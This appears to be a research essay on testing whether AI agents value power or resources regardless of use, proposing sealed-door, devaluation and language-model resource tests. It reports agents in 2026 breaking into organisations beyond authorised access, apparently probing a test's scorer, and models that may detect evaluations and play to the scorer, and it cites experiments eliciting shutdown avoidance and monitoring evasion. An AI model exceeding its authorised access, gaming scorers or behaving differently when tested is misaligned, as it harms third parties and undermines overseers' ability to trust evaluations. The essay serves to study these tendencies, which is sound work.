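Power-seeking moved the most in two of the four columns, and in one of those the differences were tiny. The largest shift in the table is towards accepting correction, which is nearly the opposite of seeking power. But power moved more than wealth in every column, so the results don't rule out a modest advantage for it.

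The figures are hard to compare across rows, because a model that already picks the matching answer 80% of the time can gain at most 20 points. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found, in tests on 36 behaviours, that steering is more reliable for those with a consistent direction inside the model, so a clearly defined concept might be easy to steer towards even if training had never rewarded it. Turner's prediction also concerns systems that act by themselves, whereas the models tested here were two small chatbots choosing between written answers.

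Instructions can have a much larger effect. Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, gave Qwen3 models 76 scenarios designed to bring out behaviour such as avoiding shutdown, evading monitoring or copying themselves. A short text added to each scenario told the model either to put finishing the task first and keep control of the resources it needed, or to be open and accept being overruled. Another model judged whether each answer proposed or endorsed the behaviour. For the 30-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, 81.69% of answers did so with the first text and 2.82% with the second. For the version without that training, the figures were 60% and 25.35%.

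Part of the drop came from refusals, which rose from 12.68% to 19.72% in the instruction-trained model. The experiment didn't include a version without added text or a comparison with other aims, so it doesn't show how the models behave by default or whether power-seeking is easier to bring out than other aims. But a few words were enough to switch most of this behaviour on or off, as you would expect if the influences behind it depended on the situation. A fixed drive would be harder to turn off, at least in what the model writes. The model might behave differently during a long task.

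### What agents did beyond their instructions in 2026

In 2026, several agents went beyond what their developers had authorised, and the clearest account of a motive points to the task they were given. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The Anadolu Agency reported break-ins by Claude models during tests that Anthropic had set up incorrectly (*Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026). If those models took the real systems for part of the exercise, they too were pursuing their task. The Next Web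 described a model that sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment, in simulation and without being asked (*GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, September 2026). This case is harder to interpret, because the attacks could have been a shortcut to the goal or a habit of attacking whatever was within reach.

These cases fit Turner's second prediction loosely, since the agents gained access that nobody meant them to have. They fit the forum objection at least as well, because a capable agent with a hard task would look for whatever helps with it. METR's finding is about as good as evidence of motive from a single episode can be, but Turner warned that an agent that seeks power for its own sake might sincerely give the task as its reason. It would be much harder to explain by prudence why an agent kept its access after the task was over, when the access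 could no longer help.

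## How can one test whether an agent values what it can never use?

If an agent keeps its access after finishing a task, one episode can't show whether it is hoarding that access or sensibly expects a similar task. An experimenter can learn more by putting something the agent has often found useful where it can never help, then measuring how highly the agent values the item, what it gives up to get it, and whether either changes with experience.

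### A test with sealed doors

Suppose an agent has trained in many buildings where keys open doors to prizes. In some other buildings, someone has bricked up the doors, so a key opens nothing. The test has five steps:

1. Check that the agent can tell a working door from a sealed one.
2. Put the agent in the same spot in both kinds of building, with and without a key, and read its value estimate each time.
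3. Repeat this with an object that has never been useful, such as a stone.
4. Place the key off the agent's route and measure how far the agent will go to fetch it.
5. Let the agent keep learning in sealed buildings, and measure again.

The experimenter should first check that the agent can tell bricks from a door. Otherwise, a high value for a useless key may only mean that the agent confused the two. One simple check is to give the agent a key and a choice between two corridors, one of which ends in bricks. An agent that chooses badly might still see the difference without using it, so the experimenter could also briefly train a copy of the agent to press a button whenever the doors are sealed. This follows Shah and colleagues, who count a model as capable of a task if a little extra training is enough for it to do the task well. The agent should also do well in ordinary buildings. *The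 LoCA Regret* (2020), which introduced a related test of how agents adapt to change, similarly requires an agent to master the original task first.

The second step needs all four combinations of key and door, because a sealed building is worse to be in with or without a key. The results in the table are invented.

| What the agent holds | Value estimate, working doors | Value estimate, sealed doors |
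|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| A stone | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| A key | 0.90 | 0.25 |

The key raises the estimate by 0.80 where it works and by 0.20 where it doesn't. But the stone raises it by 0.05 in both places, so part of the key's effect may come from holding any object at all. Subtracting the stone's effect gives a corrected ratio:

(0.20 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) = 0.15 / 0.75 = 0.20

A ratio of 0 would mean that a useless key is worth no more to the agent than a stone, and a ratio of 1 would mean that sealing the doors makes no difference to the key's value. The agent should have encountered stones about as often as keys, or the correction will include its reaction to an unfamiliar object. Averaging the differences over many buildings before dividing is also safer, because in a building where a key hardly matters, the denominator is close to zero and the ratio can take almost any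 value.

The fourth step of the test measures how far the agent will walk for each object. Suppose each extra step lowers its score by 0.01 points. If it acts on its value estimates, it will walk up to 80 extra steps for a key that works, 20 for a useless one and 5 for a stone, which gives the same ratio of 0.20. If it walks 60 extra steps for the useless key, its policy has a stronger tendency to fetch keys than its value estimate can explain. If it won't walk any extra steps for that key, the leftover value has no effect on this choice.

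The key has to be off the shortest route to a prize, because otherwise an agent that values keys and one that values prizes do the same thing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues call such situations non-distinguishing. They measure how much the wrong goal lowers the score by its regret, the gap between the agent's average score and the best possible one. Even when the key is off the route, regret can be zero if the agent has time to collect everything, so the experimenter should compute the best score for each building before using it.

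### How large a first guess would be

Whether a ratio of 0.20 is suspicious depends on how many sealed buildings the agent has trained in. After the coin agent had visited m towns where coins were useless, a coin in a new town where it could see that the shop was shut was worth 1/(m + 1) as much as in a new open town. By that formula, an agent that has trained in four sealed buildings should have a ratio of 0.20 in the next one. After 40 sealed buildings the ratio should be about 0.02, so 0.20 would be about eight times too large. An agent that had never seen a sealed building could reasonably have a ratio near 1.

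Networks won't follow the formula exactly, so a better test is to train several agents that differ only in how many sealed buildings they meet, and see whether the ratio falls as that number rises. If the ratio stays at 0.20 regardless of that number, that would be the first real sign of a want that doesn't depend on context.

If one in five sealed doors later reopened during training, a key to a sealed building still has about a fifth of its usual value, and the agent is right to keep it. The experimenter therefore has to check the training records and use a kind of seal that never came off.

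### What further learning shows

The fifth step tests whether the agent only guesses that a useless key will be useful or wants the key anyway. Suppose each round of practice consists of one useless key and a few useful ones, and removes a quarter of the value the agent still assigns to useless keys, as it did for the coin agent with shared weights. A value of 0.20 would then fall to about 0.01 after ten rounds. An agent whose estimate has barely moved after a hundred rounds is not learning in this way.

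An agent that stops fetching the key also stops learning about it, as the coin agent did with 0.12 points of value left. To avoid this, the experimenter can start some episodes with the key already in the agent's hand. The experimenter should also take some of the final measurements in sealed buildings the agent has never visited.

| After practice in sealed buildings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
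| The value and the detours both fade, in new sealed buildings too | The agent made a reasonable first guess and has learned when keys are useless |
| They fade only in the buildings where it practised | It has learned separate exceptions, and will make the same guess in the next building |
| The detours stop but a little value remains | The leftover value is too small to affect this choice |
| The value fades but the detours continue | The policy has a habit that doesn't depend on the estimate |
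| Neither fades, though the agent learns other new things normally | It has a context-free want, or its reward includes a payment for holding keys |
| Neither fades, and it learns other new things slowly as well | The network has lost much of its ability to learn |

The reward log settles the ambiguity in the fifth row, because it shows whether the agent receives points for merely holding a key.

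The last row is a real possibility. An agent that has trained for a very long time with working keys may keep its old estimate because it can no longer change any estimate. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes work by Nikishin and colleagues, who overtrained an agent on its earliest experiences for 100 steps and saw worse performance for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards. Dohare and colleagues found that standard networks facing a stream of new tasks can lose all ability to learn within a few million updates. The experimenter can check for this by teaching the agent something unrelated, such as that blue floors are slippery.

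### Options that lead nowhere

The same design works for options if the experimenter can add some that the agent can't use. Suppose a room has one working door, and adding nine more, each leading somewhere different, raises the estimate by 0.40. Adding nine sealed doors instead raises it by 0.10, and adding nine paintings of about the same size as the doors raises it by 0.04. Subtracting the paintings' effect from the other two gives a corrected ratio of 0.06/0.36, or about 0.17.

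The paintings are there because a network might just prefer busy walls. The seal has to be obvious and permanent here too, because a locked door is still a real option for an agent that often finds keys later.

The same test is convenient to run with a menu. The experimenter adds greyed-out items that the agent can't select and checks whether it gives up points to open the longer menu. The program should exclude these items from the agent's possible actions, because if the agent can press them and waste a step, its mistakes will lower the value of the longer menu and may hide a preference for it.

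Another version of the test lets the agent take any of ten branches, but they all lead to the same place, so its choice makes no difference. The result means little until the agent has followed the branches often enough to know that they join.

Comparing the two kinds of test helps identify where a preference comes from, because learning rules that count available actions respond only to the branches.

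| Source of the preference | Doors or menu items the agent can't choose | Ten branches to one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of doors or menu items as such | Raise the estimate until the agent learns they are useless | Raise the estimate until the agent learns they are useless |
| Entropy bonus included in the value | No effect | Raise the estimate for as long as the bonus stays |
| Taking the highest of several noisy estimates | No effect | Raise the estimate, but less with experience |
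| Empowerment, if the agent can't tell afterwards which branch it took | No effect | No effect |

An agent that gives up reward to enter the room with sealed doors, but ignores the paintings, has probably learned to value doors. If it gives up reward only for the branches, it may just have an entropy bonus, which the experimenter can check by switching the bonus off and repeating the test.

### Tests from animal learning

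Psychologists have long used two other ways of making a useful action useless. One, outcome devaluation, makes the reward worthless. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* describes the classic design, in which rodents learn to press a lever for food, some with much more training than others. The experimenter then puts half of them off that food, by letting them eat their fill or by making it unpleasant, and does the same to the other half with a different food. In the final test the lever delivers nothing, so the animals can't learn anything new about the food. Animals with moderate training press less if their food has lost its appeal, while those with extensive training tend to keep pressing.

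Contingency degradation breaks the link between action and reward. The food is still good, but it now arrives whether or not the animal presses the lever.

Sealing the doors makes the key useless, devaluation makes the prize worthless, and degradation gives the agent the prize whether or not it uses the key. An agent with a context-free want for keys should still want them in all three cases. Devaluation is the hardest to apply to a general resource, because the experimenter has to devalue everything the resource can lead to. If keys lead to both bread and water, the agent still has a good reason to collect them after the bread is spoiled.

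An agent can also fail the devaluation test without having any lasting want. Suppose the bread becomes worthless to the agent that learned to value a coin at 1 in the shop and 0.9 at the gate. With the same learning rate of 0.5, its next journey halves the shop's estimate but leaves the gate's at 0.9, because the agent updates the gate's estimate while the shop's is still 1. On the second journey the gate's estimate falls to 0.675. Without feedback, neither estimate would change. An agent that plans with a model of the world could stop valuing the coin as soon as it knew the bread was worthless. A test without feedback therefore shows whether an agent works out the consequences of a change. To find out whether its want depends on use, the experimenter has to restore the feedback and keep watching.

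Researchers disagree about how reliably long training produces persistence. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* reports repeated replications in animals and people, but Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, point to five failed attempts by de Wit and colleagues to produce habits in healthy people by overtraining.

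### What deep reinforcement-learning agents do

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, ran a devaluation test on a simulated robot navigating a T-shaped maze by sight. The left exit gave 1,000 points and the right exit 500. After training, the left exit gave no reward, and the robot's goal changed from a picture of the left exit to a picture of the right one. Robots trained for 40,000 or 80,000 steps mostly switched exits within the first two attempts. Those trained for 160,000 or 320,000 steps switched less often, and some set off towards the left exit before turning round. When learning continued, robots with longer training took longer to adapt.

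In *A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control*, Moskovitz, Miller and colleagues (2022) simulated contingency degradation, in which a reward stops depending on an action. Their agent contains two networks, one that chooses actions and a simpler one that learns to imitate the most frequent choices. Training penalises the first network for departing from the second. The longer the agent had earned reward by pressing a lever, the longer it kept pressing after the reward no longer depended on doing so. Removing the simpler network weakened this effect, which suggests that much of the persistence came from a stored habit rather than from a high value for the lever.

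Both results show agents adjusting slowly, not wanting something regardless of context. Designers built these agents to model habits, so the results are weak evidence of how often ordinary agents develop habits. Neither study used a resource that the agent could hold or spend.

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, tested more standard agents by changing a reward in one small region. At first, one destination gave a reward of 4 and another gave 2. The first reward then dropped to 1, and the agent trained only in the area around that destination, which it could not leave. An agent that adapted to the change would go to the second destination from almost everywhere else. PlaNet and DreamerV2, two well-known methods that plan or learn with a model of the world, did not adapt, and earlier work had found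 the same for MuZero, a third such method.

DreamerV2 learns from a store of past experience, and while that store still held the old rewards, it kept overestimating the first destination. When Wan and colleagues emptied the store and refilled it with a little random experience, the estimate for that destination became correct, but the agent forgot the rewards everywhere else. In a test with keys and sealed doors, the overestimate would look like a lasting desire for keys. The forgetting would look like the agent had learned that those keys were useless, unless the experimenter also checked that it still valued keys in buildings with working doors. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (2023) explores a remedy in which the store drops old experience only from the region that has changed.

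In a small grid, Wan and colleagues also found that an agent that hadn't adapted scored better than two that had partly adapted. It kept walking to the first destination for 1 point, while the other two mostly went back and forth and got nothing. Scores alone would have ranked the agents' adaptation in the wrong order, which is a good reason to look at their routes and estimates as well.

### Language-model agents

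A language model that works with software tools often has no readable value estimate, so the experimenter has to measure what the agent gives up to get a resource. Suppose the agent has 20 actions to finish a task and can use one of them to request extra computing credit. In half the runs the credit would speed up the work, and in the other half a notice says the account is permanently closed. The agent can also request a file of old weather readings, which is irrelevant in every run. If it requests the credit in 80% of runs where the credit is usable and 20% of runs where the account is closed, and requests the weather file in 5%, the corrected ratio is again 0.20.

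These percentages don't measure how much the agent values each item, however, because it might request something in nearly every run even if that thing is only slightly better than nothing. The experimenter can compare items more fairly by raising what the agent must give up for each one until it requests that item half the time. To check that the agent understood the notice, the experimenter can ask about it in a copy of the conversation, so that the question doesn't affect the agent's choice.

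The fifth step is also different, because a model with fixed weights loses what it learned in one conversation when the next begins. The agent needs either a long conversation in which its useless requests visibly fail, or further training that changes its weights. Schulz and Scheuber recommend starting a new conversation afterwards to see which effects last. Any notes the system saved for itself also have to be deleted, since it would read them again at the start of the new conversation.

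They also propose a devaluation test for such agents, which they haven't run. One copy of a model trains briefly to earn rewards for certain responses, and an identical copy trains for much longer. The experimenter then makes one outcome worthless, tests both copies without feedback, and checks whether they still know which response earns which outcome. If both copies keep giving the response that earned the now-worthless outcome, and neither knows well which response earns what, this would suggest that the agent has lost track of what its actions are for. If only the longer-trained copy persists, despite knowing this well, that would suggest a habit. Silencing the part of the network that links cues directly to responses, as Moskovitz and colleagues did, is a more informative test, but it is possible only where researchers can find such a part.

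A language model that requests useless credit might be continuing one of the many stories it may have read about machines that hoard power. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result from the text of the experiment. They tried this on a published study in which GPT-4's anxiety scores rose after it read traumatic stories and fell after relaxation exercises, and the other models correctly predicted both changes. The study therefore couldn't distinguish an anxious state from a plausible continuation of the text. For a tendency that comes from training, they recommend a "told copy", which reads a description of the training but doesn't go through it. If the told copy also requests the credit, the description was enough to produce the behaviour. They reviewed 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced similar states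 in them, and none of those that used a model trained on text had ruled out this explanation by such a test.

The model may also recognise that it is in a test. Repeated offers of a closed account are unusual in ordinary work, and a model that suspects a test may behave more carefully than usual or look for whatever the scorer rewards. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently doing the latter. The experimenter can hide the offer among ordinary tasks and search the model's written reasoning for remarks about tests, though finding none proves little. The experimenter can also run the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is an evaluation. If that sentence changes the request rate a great deal, the result may not carry over to real use.

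### Other ways the test can mislead

An agent can collect useless keys because it is confused rather than because it values them. Shah and colleagues show the difference with an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck and did nothing coherent. When they replaced the expert with a guide that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it followed the guide skilfully and kept losing points. Only the second behaviour looks like pursuing a wrong goal. In a sealed building, a confused agent will miss prizes that it could easily reach, and it will pick up stones about as often as keys.

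An experimenter can also misread how quickly an agent stops wanting something. *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026) compares paired copies of a language model, where only one copy in each pair had rewards that depended on its own answers. That copy later learned a new task faster. An agent that had more control in training might therefore lose interest in useless keys sooner simply because it learns everything faster. Dividing the time each agent takes to lose interest by the time it takes to learn an unrelated task would make the comparison fairer.

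An agent with a ratio of 0 may still value useless keys in other situations. It may have learned that keys are useless when doors are bricked up, yet still hoard them in a building where every prize is already gone. Sealing the doors, emptying the rooms and handing out the prizes for free test different conditions, so an agent may need to pass all three tests before anyone can say that it wants keys only for what they open.
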